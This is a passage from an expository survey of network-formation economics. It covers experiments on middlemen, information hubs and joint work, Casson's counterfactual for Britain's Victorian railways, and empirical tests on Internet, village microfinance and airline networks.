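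In a star, the centre takes a third of every trade between two outer players. In a wheel, nobody has to pay a middleman, because every pair has two separate routes. Goyal and Vega-Redondo nevertheless predict that, in large groups where two players can change several links together, the star is the only strict equilibrium with any links.

A wheel could break if two traders on opposite sides linked to each other and each cut one old link, which would leave a line with the two of them in the middle. With 50 traders, a value of 10 per trade and a link price of 40 for each side, everyone in the wheel earns 165. After the change, the two traders would each earn about 258, mostly from fees on trades between other people.

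If players change only one link at a time, the wheel is stable, because a new link across it costs each of the two traders 40 and brings them nothing until they cut existing links. So the prediction depends on how well pairs can coordinate.

In *Brokerage*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2020) ran this game with groups of 50 and the same values. They compared Goyal and Vega-Redondo's rule for fees with one that gives middlemen on the shortest route a share even if the traders could go another way. The star is pairwise stable under both rules, but the wheel is stable only under Goyal and Vega-Redondo's, which lets traders avoid fees by having a second route. Under the shortest-route rule, traders on opposite sides of a large wheel gain by linking directly, because the link cuts the fees they pay and earns them fees from others.

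| Network of 50 traders | Total payoff | Highest income | Median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 8,330 | 2,205 | 125 |
| Wheel | 8,250 | 165 | 165 |

The star is efficient, and the wheel is only 1% less efficient because it has one more link than necessary. But 49 of the 50 traders earn more in the wheel, so the choice between the two networks is almost entirely about how earnings are divided.

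The fee rule determined which kind of network the groups formed. When only unavoidable middlemen earned fees, the groups built several joined rings, and the top earner made about twice the median income. When middlemen on the shortest route earned fees, the groups built something close to a star, and the top earner made about 15 times the median.

In both cases the players followed their immediate incentives. Two links are enough for a trader to avoid depending on a middleman who can't be bypassed, and about half of the traders ended up with exactly two. Under the shortest-route rule, an ordinary trader does best with one link to the hub, while the hub gains from more links. About half of the traders had one link by the end, and the main middleman almost never lost the position from one ten-second interval to the next.

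Neither kind of group was as efficient as the network it resembled. Almost all possible trades took place, but the groups paid for more links than the 49 in an efficient network. With unavoidable middlemen, the groups kept about 70 links and earned 80% of the highest possible total. Under the shortest-route rule, groups began the paid period with 121 links and 28% of that total, and finished with 79 links and 70%.

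A later version of the study, *Brokerage* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2022), adds groups of 10 and 100. Under the shortest-route rule, the top earner's income rose from about 2 times the median in groups of 10 to 16 times in groups of 50 and 35 times in groups of 100. Under the unavoidable-middleman rule, it stayed between 2 and 3 times the median. Simulations of best-responding players had predicted nearly full efficiency under both rules, but in the experiment efficiency fell sharply under the shortest-route rule as groups grew.

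This happened because traders competed to become the hub. In groups of 100, traders with a single link earned 176 on average and those with 20 to 25 links earned 184, but those with 10 to 15 links lost 112 because they paid for many links without earning the fees a hub collects. In theory the star is slightly more efficient than the wheel, but traders lost much more than that difference by competing to be at its centre.

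Falk and Kosfeld attributed the absence of star networks in groups of four to envy. Choi and colleagues suggest that envy matters less in large groups, because people in Fehr and Schmidt's model dislike the average gap between their own income and other people's. If one person earns ten times as much as each of the others, the average gap for each of the others is three times their own income in a group of four and less than a fifth of it in a group of 50.

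This argument works for a rich centre but not for one who earns less than everybody else, as in Falk and Kosfeld's predicted star, because the average gap is then the same in a group of any size. Outer traders in the experiment also had a selfish reason to link to the hub, so the results do not show whether they minded the hub's income and linked anyway.

### Gathering information for the group

In the games described so far, each person's value to others is fixed. Andrea Galeotti and Sanjeev Goyal (2010) let that value depend on effort. In their model, known as the law of the few, players can buy units of information themselves or link to people who have bought some. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

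They predict that in a strict equilibrium the whole group buys only as much information as one isolated person would, however large the group is, because nobody wants more than that at the going price. A few hubs buy all of it and everyone else links to them. Once a hub holds enough, a link is cheaper than buying the same units again.

Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, tested this with 152 people in Utrecht, who played in groups of four. Access to *y* units of information was worth *y*(29 − *y*) points, and each unit cost 5 points to buy, so a person with no links would do best to buy 12. The median player did have access to exactly 12 units, but the groups bought more than 12 in total, and they bought more when links were more expensive. They bought 15.2 units on average when a link cost 10 points and 19.5 when it cost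 36.

Goyal and colleagues think hubs were exploiting their position. A hub who buys slightly less can expect the outer players to make up the difference, because if they dropped the link they would lose access to everything the hub still buys. Each outer player then buys the missing units separately, so the group pays for the same units several times.

As a result, groups earned less than in the worst equilibrium. With a link price of 10, equilibrium totals range from 696 to 726, and the median group earned 680. At a price of 36, the only equilibrium total is 648, and the median group earned 611. These losses are modest. At the lower price, the median group still earned 92% of the highest possible total, which is 740 and comes from a star whose centre buys 14 units.

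Choi, Goyal and Moisan tested the same theory in large groups in *Connectors and Influencers*. The hub either bought information for everyone or relied on what others bought, and what players could see affected the group's welfare.

### Paying people to be useful

A hub who buys information for everyone bears a cost that the others avoid. Players might be more willing to take this position if they were rewarded for it, as programmers gain reputation when others use their code. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2013), in *Superstars Need Social Benefits*, tested this in Amsterdam with groups of four and eight who played Galeotti and Goyal's game for 50 rounds. Making a link cost 20 points, and in some groups players received 12 points for each link that someone else made to them.

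One unit of information was worth 50 points, two were worth 80, three 90 and four 94. Each unit cost between 22 and 29 points, depending on the player. In the equilibrium star, the centre buys two units, because a third would cost at least 22 points and bring the centre only 10. For the whole group of eight, a third unit is worth 80 points and a fourth 32, so it would be efficient for the centre to buy four.

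| Star of eight, units cost the centre 22 | Centre earns | Each outer player earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, no rewards | 36 | 60 | 456 |
| Four units, no rewards | 6 | 74 | 524 |
| Two units, with rewards | 120 | 60 | 540 |
| Four units, with rewards | 90 | 74 | 608 |

The theory predicts that rewards make no difference in a single round. Players cannot change how many links they receive by changing only their own choice, so their best responses stay the same. Over many rounds, however, the outer players can threaten to leave a centre who buys too little, though this can work only if the centre wants their links.

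Of the 14 groups with rewards, 11 settled on one network for more than five rounds in a row, and all 11 networks were stars. Only 3 of the 13 groups without rewards settled on one. On a scale where 0 means that everyone buys two units alone and 1 is the highest possible total, groups with rewards averaged 0.67 and those without averaged 0.27.

Four of the six eight-player groups with rewards settled on stars whose centre bought more than two units. These stars were efficient or nearly so. They emerged after a contest in which several players bought large amounts until all but one gave up. Unlike the contest among middlemen, this one benefited the rest of the group, since everyone linked to a contender could use what that contender bought.

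With rewards, groups of four settled only on the two-unit star. At that size, a centre who buys the efficient three units earns less than an outer player in the ordinary star, so players have little reason to compete to be the centre.

The centres' extra purchases fit self-interest better than generosity, because three of the four large buyers cut back to two units or fewer in the final round, when losing links no longer mattered.

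Efficiency and equality improved together, because when the centre buys four units instead of two, the total rises and the gap between the centre and the others shrinks from 60 points to 16. The experimenters supplied the reward money, which a real group would have to find, perhaps from advertisers. But even without the rewards, a four-unit star is worth 524 to the group, compared with 232 if all eight players buy their own two units.

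### Too few links in joint work

In the information game, one person's purchase replaces another's. In joint work, effort by one partner often makes effort by the other more productive. Horvath (2024), in *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, studied this case online with 420 people in groups of five and nine. Each player chose an effort *x* and bought links, and earned

10*x* − 2*x*² + λ*x* × (total effort of direct contacts) − link price × (links bought),

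where λ measures how strongly partners' efforts reinforce each other. Either player could create a link alone, and both benefited from it.

The complete network is efficient in every version of this experiment. It is also always an equilibrium, and the only one when link costs are low. It should be easy to reach, because the same strategy works for everyone and players do not have to agree on who will be the centre.

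Players nevertheless left out many links, as the averages for the last ten of the 30 rounds show.

| Group size | λ | Link price | Links formed | Payoff relative to the complete equilibrium | Payoff relative to the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 84% | 66% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 80% | 65% | 32% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1 | 69% | 48% | 11% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 60% | 34% | 7% |
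| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 79% | 34% | 16% |

The last column is much lower because even in the complete equilibrium players choose too little effort, ignoring what it does for their partners.

A few missing links can greatly reduce payoffs because their effects multiply. With nine players, λ = 0.4 and a link price of 1, each player in the complete equilibrium chooses an effort of 12.5 and earns 308.5. If everyone had six contacts instead of eight, a quarter fewer, the best effort would fall to 6.25 and the payoff to about 75, roughly a quarter of its previous level.

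Selfishness does not explain the missing links, since most would have benefited the players who failed to buy them. In the first version in the table, 99% of the missing links would have been profitable. In four of the five versions, players also put in more effort than the theory predicts for the network they had built.

Horvath found that people linked only to those who made the most effort, even when they would have earned more by also linking to someone less active. Confusion about the payoffs does not seem to be the main reason, because groups who saw exactly what each extra link would earn them did not form significantly more links. Lowering the cost of links did not significantly increase their number either. A subsidy for links, the obvious remedy when players ignore benefits to others, might therefore do little when people choose partners by how their effort ranks.

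Groups can also fail when they need the network for a common task. Michael Kearns, Stephen Judd and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik (2012) had 36 people buy links to build a network and then use it to reach agreement. They did much worse than participants in the team's earlier experiments, who had worked on ready-made networks, partly because their self-built networks made the task difficult.

### Short games with the network on screen

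In most of these experiments, players saw far more of the network than people usually know about their own. In the one-way game, everyone saw every link. When Choi and colleagues showed players only the part of the network they needed to work out their payoff, large groups broke apart even more. The 37% that groups of 50 achieved may therefore overstate what people would achieve if they could not see beyond their own contacts.

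The length of a game can bias the result in either direction. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment, groups of eight with rewards never settled before round 21, so a 20-round experiment would have found no lasting stars among them. The shortest-route traders were still becoming more efficient when their six minutes ended. More time would not necessarily have helped the one-way groups of 50, who earned 32% of the possible total in their last two rounds, less than their average over all five rounds.

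These groups also started at full size, whereas real networks often grow from a few members. Choi and colleagues suggest that a group might coordinate better if it started small and added people gradually. Their experiment had 480 participants but only four separate groups of each kind, so it provides few independent tests.

The trading game omits much of what would make a dominant middleman important. The experimenters fixed the fees, and players earned about €16 on average, including €5 for turning up. A real hub with 15 times the ordinary income could raise its prices or buy out a rival, and its customers would have years to form links that bypass it.

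## Victorian railways compared with a planned network

By 1913, investors had put £1,282 million into Britain's railways, and the network was close to its greatest length, at about 20,000 miles. Nobody had designed it as a whole, so historians can compare it with a planned network.

### One bill at a time

Anyone who could raise the money could form a railway company and propose a route. The company then needed an Act of Parliament, mainly because landowners would not always sell voluntarily. In *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911*, Shaw-Taylor and You contrast this with Belgium and France, where governments later took a larger part in planning.

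For about a year from mid-1844, a department of the government's Board of Trade examined proposed lines and advised Parliament on them. The reviews ended in July 1845, as the speculative boom known as the Railway Mania neared its peak. According to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015), promoters were preparing an estimated 1,263 new railways that autumn for the next session of Parliament. Parliament tended to judge each bill on its own costs and benefits, without considering how the line would affect the rest of the network. It passed 272 railway acts in 1846. Companies left over a third of the mileage authorised between 1844 and 1847 unbuilt, but the network still grew from 2,148 miles in 1844 to 6,805 in 1853.

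### Casson's alternative network

Mark Casson, an economist at the University of Reading, designed an alternative network for Britain and published it in his 2009 book *The World's First Railway System*. Ortúñez Goicolea describes its main rules in a review. The network had to serve towns with more than 3,000 people in 1831 and those with more than 1,500 in 1914. Casson took train speeds and connections from Bradshaw's railway guide for 1911, set the number of trains per day, and allowed at least five minutes for changing trains.

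Nine rules of thumb guided the layout, including Steiner geometry, in which lines can meet at junctions away from the towns. If three towns are each 10 miles from the other two, direct lines between them need 30 miles of route, while three lines that meet in the middle need only 17.3. Each trip is then 11.5 miles instead of 10.

To estimate how many people would travel between two towns, Casson used a gravity model, in which traffic rises with the towns' populations and falls with the distance between them. An earlier paper, *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914*, sets out ways to score a network:

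- how much of the country it covers;
- the average journey time between a sample of places;
- how far people can travel from major centres in a given time.

Casson concluded that 13,000 miles of railway could have done the work of the 20,000 that were built, a saving of 35%. Construction costs would have fallen by only about 25%, because the smaller network would have needed more facilities in some places. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts these estimates and puts the saving at around 15% of a year's GDP. Running costs would also have been lower, since companies had to maintain track and staff signal boxes however few trains they ran. *Modelling Networks* (2013), a report of a lecture by Casson, gives the actual length as 18,000 miles, which would make the saving in mileage 28%.

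By the 25% estimate, the actual network cost about a third more than Casson's alternative. This ratio is not a price of anarchy, because his network may not be the cheapest possible and the actual one may not have been an equilibrium.

The main sources of waste were duplicate routes and badly placed hubs (the stations and junctions where lines met). The network also had too many dead-end branches and too few cross-country lines, particularly around London and other large cities. Casson studied more than 2,000 sets of plans that promoters had deposited with the authorities and found that many unbuilt lines would have been more useful than many that companies built.

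### Territory, junctions and towns

Like the rival providers in Rossin's models, railway companies built duplicate lines to take traffic from existing ones. They also built lines to stop others from entering their territory. Casson (2021), in *Public service or private profit?*, gives the example of the Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway, which filled its area with lines but still failed to keep rivals out. The Great Northern took advantage of local dissatisfaction with the Lancashire & Yorkshire to build a suburban system in West Yorkshire.

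When a rival company built a line into an area, it tried to reach the local company's hub and divert its traffic. The local company tried to obstruct the line and break connections. Britain therefore had more and larger hubs than Casson's network, but many were poorly designed for changing trains, and companies often tried to make changing difficult. In Wales, neighbouring towns could be cut off from each other because their lines belonged to different companies.

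Towns added to the pressure because each wanted its own line, and MPs promoted their constituencies at the expense of neighbouring ones. An MP who gave up a local line for a better national network would have been blamed at home, while other places got most of the benefit.

By 1910 many former rivals were cooperating. The Great Western and the London & South Western, for instance, agreed to stop competing for boat traffic at Plymouth. Such agreements made better use of the network, but the companies had already paid for the surplus lines, and almost all of the track stayed open.

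### The managers' dilemma

Campbell and Turner ask whether railway managers in the 1840s expanded out of incompetence or because their rivals left them little choice. They liken the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the others, whatever they do, but all would be better off if nobody did.

The London & South Western's history shows the threat managers faced. In 1843 it had the only railway between London and Southampton, an 80-mile route. By 1850 passengers could take an 88-mile route instead, travelling most of the way with the Great Western and using the London & South Western only for the last 32 miles. The Great Western could win these passengers by cutting fares on a short extension of its main line.

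Campbell and Turner measured competition across the whole network by calculating the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removing each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers could still complete their journeys by rail. The share of stretches with no substitute was 67% in 1843 and had fallen to 18% for those same lines by 1850.

They next asked how the companies of 1843 would have fared under three strategies, assuming that other companies would have built any line an established company did not.

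| Strategy of established companies, 1843–1850 | Average share of routes with no rival, 1850 | London & South Western |
|---|---|---|
| Neither merge nor expand | 46% | 59% |
| Merge only | 55% | 59% |
| Merge and expand, as they did | 66% | 88% |

The companies that would otherwise have faced the most competition expanded the most. Among 17 companies with full accounts in 1850, one with twice the mileage of another earned about 25% more profit per pound of capital.

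As a group, however, the established companies did poorly. Their average return on capital fell from 4.7% in 1843 to 3.3% in 1850. Dividends across the industry fell from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850.

These results fit a prisoner's dilemma but do not prove there was one. The comparison of strategies measures freedom from rivals rather than profit, and a defensive line could have cost more than the traffic it protected was worth. Large companies may have been more profitable because they already had the best routes. If the assumption that someone else would have built every line is right, an established company's decision to expand affected only who owned a line. Even an agreement among all the established companies would not have prevented the waste, because new companies could still have entered.

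A loss to shareholders is not necessarily a loss to the country. Between 1843 and 1850, the established companies' average fares per mile fell by 15% in first class and 25% in third class. Railways also reached 238 new districts, which were less profitable to serve but home to 6.2 million people.

### Odlyzko's reply

Casson argues that Britain could have avoided most of the waste if the Board of Trade had kept and strengthened its planning role in 1845. Odlyzko replies that planners at the time shared the promoters' mistaken beliefs and would probably have built an even less efficient network.

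One of these beliefs was that most traffic would run between major cities. It made people favour "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible from one city to another and bypassed the towns between them. Robert Peel, prime minister during the early part of the Mania, championed one such line, the Trent Valley line, which shortened the journey from London to Manchester by bypassing Birmingham.

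Most passengers made short trips. Promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31 miles, but in early 1843 the average was 14. Odlyzko found that many other companies had overestimated journey lengths by about a factor of two.

Odlyzko's *The Forgotten Discovery of Gravity Models* uses an example to show why trips between a railway's end cities matter less than they seem to. Two cities of 100,000 people lie 250 miles apart, with two towns of 25,000 between them, each 100 miles from the nearer city. If traffic falls with the square of distance and fares rise in proportion to distance, trips between the two cities bring in 29% of revenue. A line that bypassed the towns would therefore lose convenient access to most of its market. Henri-Guillaume Desart, a Belgian engineer, discovered a gravity model in 1846, but British observers mostly ignored or misunderstood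 it.

Planners also did not expect traffic to grow steadily. Odlyzko found no prospectus from before 1850 that forecast continuing growth. In 1849 *The Times* predicted that traffic would nearly double by 1875, and a leading financial analyst dismissed the forecast as "visionary". Railway revenues had doubled by 1857. Unlike Casson, a planner in 1845 would thus not have designed a network for the traffic of 1914.

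The Board of Trade was also poorly placed to plan a national network. It had no railway engineers and could assess only schemes that promoters were already preparing. Its scrutiny may have had little effect on how strict Parliament was, since Parliament approved 49% of the schemes it considered both in 1845, with the Board's advice, and in 1846, without it. The Board also could not reverse some costly earlier decisions. Casson's network has one trunk line for London's traffic to both Bristol and Southampton, but by 1845 each city already had its own profitable line to London.

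Odlyzko also cites the engineer John Hawkshaw, who had recognised the importance of local traffic early on. In 1852 Hawkshaw told a meeting of leading engineers that much money had been wasted but that government planning would have been worse. "Rigid unbending straight lines would have been laid down", he said. The record of the meeting contains no objection.

### Rivalry or ignorance?

Railway Gazette describes Casson's network as the most efficient possible given the knowledge of the time. Odlyzko's evidence makes that hard to accept, since the design relies on gravity models and 1914 traffic. Casson's comparison shows how much a planner with hindsight could have saved, which is more than a planner at the time could have.

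It is less certain that real planners would have done worse than the companies. The Board of Trade supported the Trent Valley line. But in November 1845 *The Times* attacked the Board for favouring existing railways over direct lines and for wanting many branches and few trunk lines. The policy it described sounds closer to Casson's network than to Peel's ideal. Silence at a meeting is also weak evidence that other engineers agreed with Hawkshaw. Odlyzko himself thinks Hawkshaw would almost surely have designed a better network if given a free hand, so the outcome would have depended on who was in charge.

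Early ignorance also cannot directly explain most of the surplus mileage. Casson's network is about 7,000 miles shorter than the actual one, and in 1853 the actual network was only 6,805 miles long. Experts in the 1850s estimated that 14% to 25% of its cost had been wasted. If a quarter of its mileage was unnecessary, about 1,700 miles were surplus, so companies must have built the other 5,000 or more later. By then engineers widely regarded direct lines as a mistake. *The Railway Mania of the 1860s* puts the network's growth between 1860 and 1870 at about 5,000 miles.

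Early mistakes could still have caused some of this later waste, because companies had to fit new lines around old ones. But Parliament kept approving lines in much the same way for the rest of the century, and Odlyzko accepts that stronger intervention after 1850 could have avoided some of the waste. His case against planning is therefore much stronger for the 1840s than for the later decades, when companies built most of the network.

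The different kinds of waste also appear to have different causes. Mistaken beliefs about demand can explain the neglect of cross-country routes and many of the dead-end branches, which promoters expected to feed passengers into the main lines. They cannot explain why companies made it hard to change to a rival's trains, since doing so benefited a company at passengers' expense however well it understood demand.

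Duplicate main lines were often the result of both selfishness and error. Their promoters hoped to take traffic from an existing company, but they overestimated how much there was to take and underestimated the cost of building. By Odlyzko's reconstruction, investors around 1845 expected the network to cost £23,000 per mile and earn £3,000 per mile a year by 1853. The actual figures were £38,900 and £2,530, so each pound invested brought in about half the revenue they had expected. Most models of network formation assume that players know what a link will cost and what it will bring them. Equally selfish promoters with that knowledge would have built fewer of these lines.

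The 25% saving therefore includes losses from ignorance and Parliament's decisions as well as from selfish choice, and it leaves out any benefit that passengers got from competition. That benefit may have been temporary, since companies later fixed prices and tacitly agreed to compete on quality instead of fares.

A similar study of a railway system that began with a plan could help separate these causes. Odlyzko suggests Belgium, whose government had designed and built a unified network of 345 miles by the early 1840s, although private companies later added to it. If Belgium's network was as wasteful as Britain's, early ignorance would look like the more important cause. If it was much less wasteful, that would strengthen the case that rivalry between companies caused the waste in Britain.

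## Tests on other networks that already exist

Casson drew up a planned alternative to Britain's railways and compared the two. Nobody has done so for most other networks. Researchers have instead used three methods. Some computed an equilibrium network and checked whether its links exist in the real one. Others recorded how links change when people's reasons for having them change. Others estimated players' payoffs from the links they chose, then simulated a different policy.

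### Looking for equilibrium links on the Internet

*Navigable Networks as Nash Equilibria of Navigation Games* (Gulyás, Bíró and colleagues, 2014) uses the same one-way greedy-routing game as Lenzner and Machaira. A link to a contact helps a player reach everyone who is nearer to that contact than to the player, so each player buys the fewest links that together cover everyone else. If towns A, B and C lie along a road in that order, A needs only a link to B, because B is nearer to C than A is.

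Gulyás and colleagues computed this equilibrium for several real networks and counted how many of the equilibrium's links exist in each real network. When several equilibria tied, they used the one with the shortest links.

| Network | Source of positions | Actual links | Equilibrium links | Share of equilibrium links that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Inferred from the links | 28,361 | 5,490 | 83% |
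| US airports | Inferred from the links | 1,973 | 328 | 84% |
| US airports | Geography | 1,973 | 643 | 10% |
| Hungarian roads | Geography | Not counted | 9,808 | 89% |
| Human brain | Anatomy | 17,865 | 2,591 | 89% |

The Internet row covers about 4,900 of the Internet's best-connected networks. Two of them picked at random are linked 0.2% of the time, so 83% is far above chance. But chance is too easy a standard, because the positions are derived from the links. The method gives well-connected networks central positions and places the rest to make the observed links as likely as possible. Linked pairs therefore tend to end up close together, which is where the game predicts links.

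The airport network suggests that it matters a great deal whether positions are physical or inferred from the network. Gulyás and colleagues expected physical locations to work particularly well, but only 10% of the predicted flights existed, about twice what chance would give. With positions inferred from the flights, the figure rose to 84%. Their explanation is that passengers care more about the number of changes than about miles, so a large hub is effectively close to everywhere. This is plausible, but they needed it only because physical locations had predicted the flights poorly. A good match is not automatic, however. It was poor for a network of people who vouch for one another's encryption keys, which there is no reason to expect to carry messages well.

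The road and brain results don't have this problem, because they use physical positions. But brain regions do not choose links for private benefit, and governments plan main roads. Equilibria of the one-way game are also efficient, so a planner could build the same network. So we can't tell from a match whether selfish choice, planning or evolution produced a network.

The Internet comparison is also weak evidence of efficiency. The Internet has five times as many links as the equilibrium network, and only 16% of its links belong to the equilibrium. Even with the extra links, greedy routing works for just 87% of pairs. Under the game's cost function, the Internet therefore has unnecessary links and lacks some necessary ones. Gulyás and colleagues attribute the extra links to the need to survive failures and to other purposes that the game leaves out. They are probably right, but a model that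 included those purposes would have a different efficient network.

The computed equilibrium may be more useful as a guide to repairing a network. In the networks tested, adding the missing equilibrium links increased the number of links by 2% to 5% and made greedy routing work between every pair of nodes.

### Large and small players on the Internet

In the greedy-routing game, every destination is equally important, but a small internet provider needs a good connection to a major carrier more than to another small provider. In *Network Formation Games with Heterogeneous Players and the Internet Structure*, Meirom, Mannor and Orda (2013) therefore adapt the consent version of the total-distance game. Each player multiplies its distances to major players by a weight *A* before adding them to its distances to minor players, and both sides pay *c* for a link.

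If *c* is between 1 and *A*, the major players all link to one another. In the best stable network, every minor player has one link, and all these links go to the same major player.

Suppose *A* is 10 and *c* is 3. A link between a minor player and a second major player would save the minor player 10 and the major player 1, and each would pay 3 for it. The group would gain 5, but the major player would lose 2 and so would refuse the link. The efficient network links every minor player to every major player. Players could sustain it if the minor players paid the major players to accept the links.

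With 10 major and 100 minor players, the best stable network has a total cost 12% higher than the efficient one. With 1,000 minor players the gap is 2%, and Meirom and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two costs, called the price of stability, approaches 1 as minor players increasingly outnumber major ones. The players don't choose better in the larger group, since each minor player still lacks nine worthwhile links. The ratio falls because distances between minor players, which those links would not shorten, make up a growing share of the total cost.

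Meirom and colleagues report that a preliminary analysis of Internet data supports their findings. This does not show that the real Internet is nearly efficient, because the price of stability describes only the best stable network, and the model has many others. They also doubt that the Internet has reached any equilibrium, since networks keep entering, closing, merging and signing new kinds of contract.

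### Indian villages after microfinance arrived

Researchers can also learn about externalities by watching what happens when some people's reasons to link change. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) does this with microfinance, small loans to poor households. In 2006 a lender planned to enter 75 villages in Karnataka, India. It had entered 43 by the end of 2010, when a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. Surveys in 2006 and 2012 recorded who visited, lent to, advised and prayed with whom.

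Banerjee and colleagues used household characteristics from 2006, such as whether a household included a woman of eligible age, to predict which households were likely to borrow. They could then compare similar pairs of households in villages with and without the lender.

| Pair of households | Existing tie survived: no lender, lender | New tie formed: no lender, lender |
|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely to borrow | 48.2%, 42.4% | 7.5%, 5.2% |
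| One likely, one unlikely | 45.7%, 40.8% | 7.3%, 5.7% |
| Both likely to borrow | 49.0%, 47.1% | 9.6%, 8.2% |

Borrowers had less need of their friends' money, so it isn't surprising that they let some friendships lapse. But ties between two households unlikely to borrow weakened at least as much, although these households should have needed each other more if their borrowing neighbours withdrew. The evidence that their ties weakened *more* than those between likely borrowers is less secure, and most of it fades once the comparison controls for other differences between households.

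Groups of three people unlikely to borrow, who all had ties with one another, were also less likely to stay intact, by 7.8 percentage points from a base of 25.2%. Losing a mutual friend who borrowed therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Ties through which people gave advice weakened, as well as those involving money.

The lender chose the 43 villages itself, so they may have differed from the others in some way that the surveys missed. A second study, in Hyderabad, avoids this problem because the lender there picked 52 of 104 neighbourhoods at random to enter first and reached the rest about two years later. All lending stopped in 2010. In 2012, households in the early neighbourhoods still had about a fifth fewer local ties than those in the later ones, and the decline again included ties between households that were both unlikely to borrow.

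The Hyderabad study has no earlier survey of ties and estimates who knew whom from questions such as how many local households with five or more children a person knew. In both places, the decline in ties is statistically significant by the usual standard among unlikely borrowers, but falls just short of it overall. Since the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement that unlikely borrowers lost ties is fairly convincing.

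### How a loan to one household affects its neighbours

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people form and keep friendships by going out, for example to a tea shop, without choosing whom they will meet. If borrowers go out less, everyone else has less reason to go out.

In a three-person version, each person chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. Going out brings 0.2*e* in enjoyment and a disutility of *e*²/2. Two people meet with a probability equal to the product of their efforts, and a meeting is worth 0.2 to each of them. In equilibrium all three choose an effort of 1/3, and each pair meets 11.1% of the time.

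Now suppose one of them takes out a loan and values a meeting at only 0.05. That person's effort falls to 0.23. The other two can expect fewer meetings, so they each reduce their effort to 0.31, and the chance that they meet each other falls to 9.5%, even though they value each other's company as much as before.

The three also went out too little before the loan. If all of them had chosen an effort of 1, each would have had a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0.056, but nobody takes into account the benefit to the people they meet. This resembles the usual shortage of links that benefit third parties, but the externality here comes from the effort of meeting people, so it arises even if a friendship affects no one outside it.

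In the full model, unlikely borrowers can lose the most ties. This may happen if they gain a lot from friendships with likely borrowers, who gain less in return and become choosier once they have another source of credit.

The lost ties seem to have left unlikely borrowers with less help from friends when their income fell. In the Hyderabad neighbourhoods that the lender entered later, unlikely borrowers cut non-food spending by about 0.06 rupees for each rupee of income they lost. In the early neighbourhoods, they cut it by about 0.13 rupees. Likely borrowers showed no detectable change. Banerjee and colleagues caution that microfinance could also have affected spending in other ways, for example by making borrowers less willing to help the poor through a common fund.

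These results are good evidence that one household's choices affect ties between others. They do not show how far the villages were from an efficient network, before or after the lender came. A village with fewer ties and more credit could have a higher total payoff, and Banerjee and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should discourage microfinance. The claim that people go out too little also depends on the model, which Banerjee and colleagues say is consistent with the data but not necessarily the right explanation.

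### Working out what a route is worth to an airline

To say how much a network loses, a researcher needs the players' payoffs. Airlines are a promising case because fares, passenger numbers and schedules are on record. Each airline plans its own routes, but nobody plans the routes of the whole industry. Yuan and Barwick (2024), in *Network Competition in the Airline Industry*, studied flights between 87 American cities from 2007 to 2014 and inferred payoffs in four steps:

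- Fares and passenger numbers indicate what travellers will pay. They value a nonstop flight at about $200 more than one with a change.
- If airlines set the most profitable fares, those fares imply a cost of about $95 for carrying one more passenger.
- If airlines add flights until the last one just pays for itself, that flight's cost equals the profit it brings, which averages $7,753 a day.
- If airlines enter only routes that pay, the routes they fly set an upper limit on the fixed cost of a route, and the routes they avoid set a lower limit. The average is between $5,100 and $5,600 a day.

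An extra nonstop flight earns about $6,730 a day on its own route and $1,310 from passengers who combine it with another flight, but it reduces the airline's earnings from existing services by about $300. Yuan and Barwick simulated airlines that ignore a flight's effects on their other routes. These airlines offered 3% fewer nonstop flights and 22% fewer connections. Their profits before fixed costs fell by 8.5%, and consumer surplus, the value travellers place on their trips minus the fare, fell by 2.8%.

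Yuan and Barwick call this a network externality, but it lies within a single company. The simulation measures what an airline gains by planning its routes together, which real airlines already do. The industry's network could still be inefficient because airlines ignore the profits they take from rivals and any benefit to travellers that they cannot charge for.

A simulated merger addresses that question more directly because it turns two players into one. Combining Alaska Airlines and Virgin America in early 2014 raises consumer surplus by 0.56%. The merged airline cuts flights by 38% on routes both had flown and starts nonstop service on 52 new routes.

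However, the numbers behind this simulation are hard to reconcile. The simulation starts with 504 nonstop routes for the two airlines, 87 of them flown by both, but the paper's own table for that quarter lists only 55 routes for Alaska and 22 for Virgin America. Another table swaps the main hubs of Alaska and Frontier, putting Alaska's in Denver and Frontier's in Seattle. The size of the merger's effects is therefore doubtful. *Price Competition and Endogenous Product Choice in Networks* (Bontemps, Gualdani and Remmy, 2023) supports the broader point, finding that route changes also play an important part in the outcome of the merger between American Airlines and US Airways.

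A more basic limit is that the method works out airlines' costs by assuming that their choices are profitable. If an airline flew a loss-making route to keep a rival out, as Victorian railways sometimes did when they built lines, the method would tend to underestimate the cost of running the route and so miss the waste.

Yuan and Barwick also do not compute an efficient network, because 3,741 pairs of cities give each airline 2^3,741 possible sets of routes, far too many to compare. They search for equilibria starting from the routes that airlines actually flew, take the hubs as given, and rule out only profitable changes to one or two routes at a time. A much better network could exist that differs from the observed one in many routes.

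### When the model decides what is efficient

Even with good estimates of payoffs, whether an observed network counts as efficient depends on which externalities the model includes. In research alliances, for example, firms learn from their partners but may also take business from rivals. In Goyal and Joshi's model of patent races, where rivals lose from every partnership, the efficient network for four firms can have just one link. *R&D Networks* uses a different model and finds that the complete network is efficient when the effects of collaboration and competition are weak, but may not be when they are strong. The same set of alliances could therefore have too many links in one model and too few in another.

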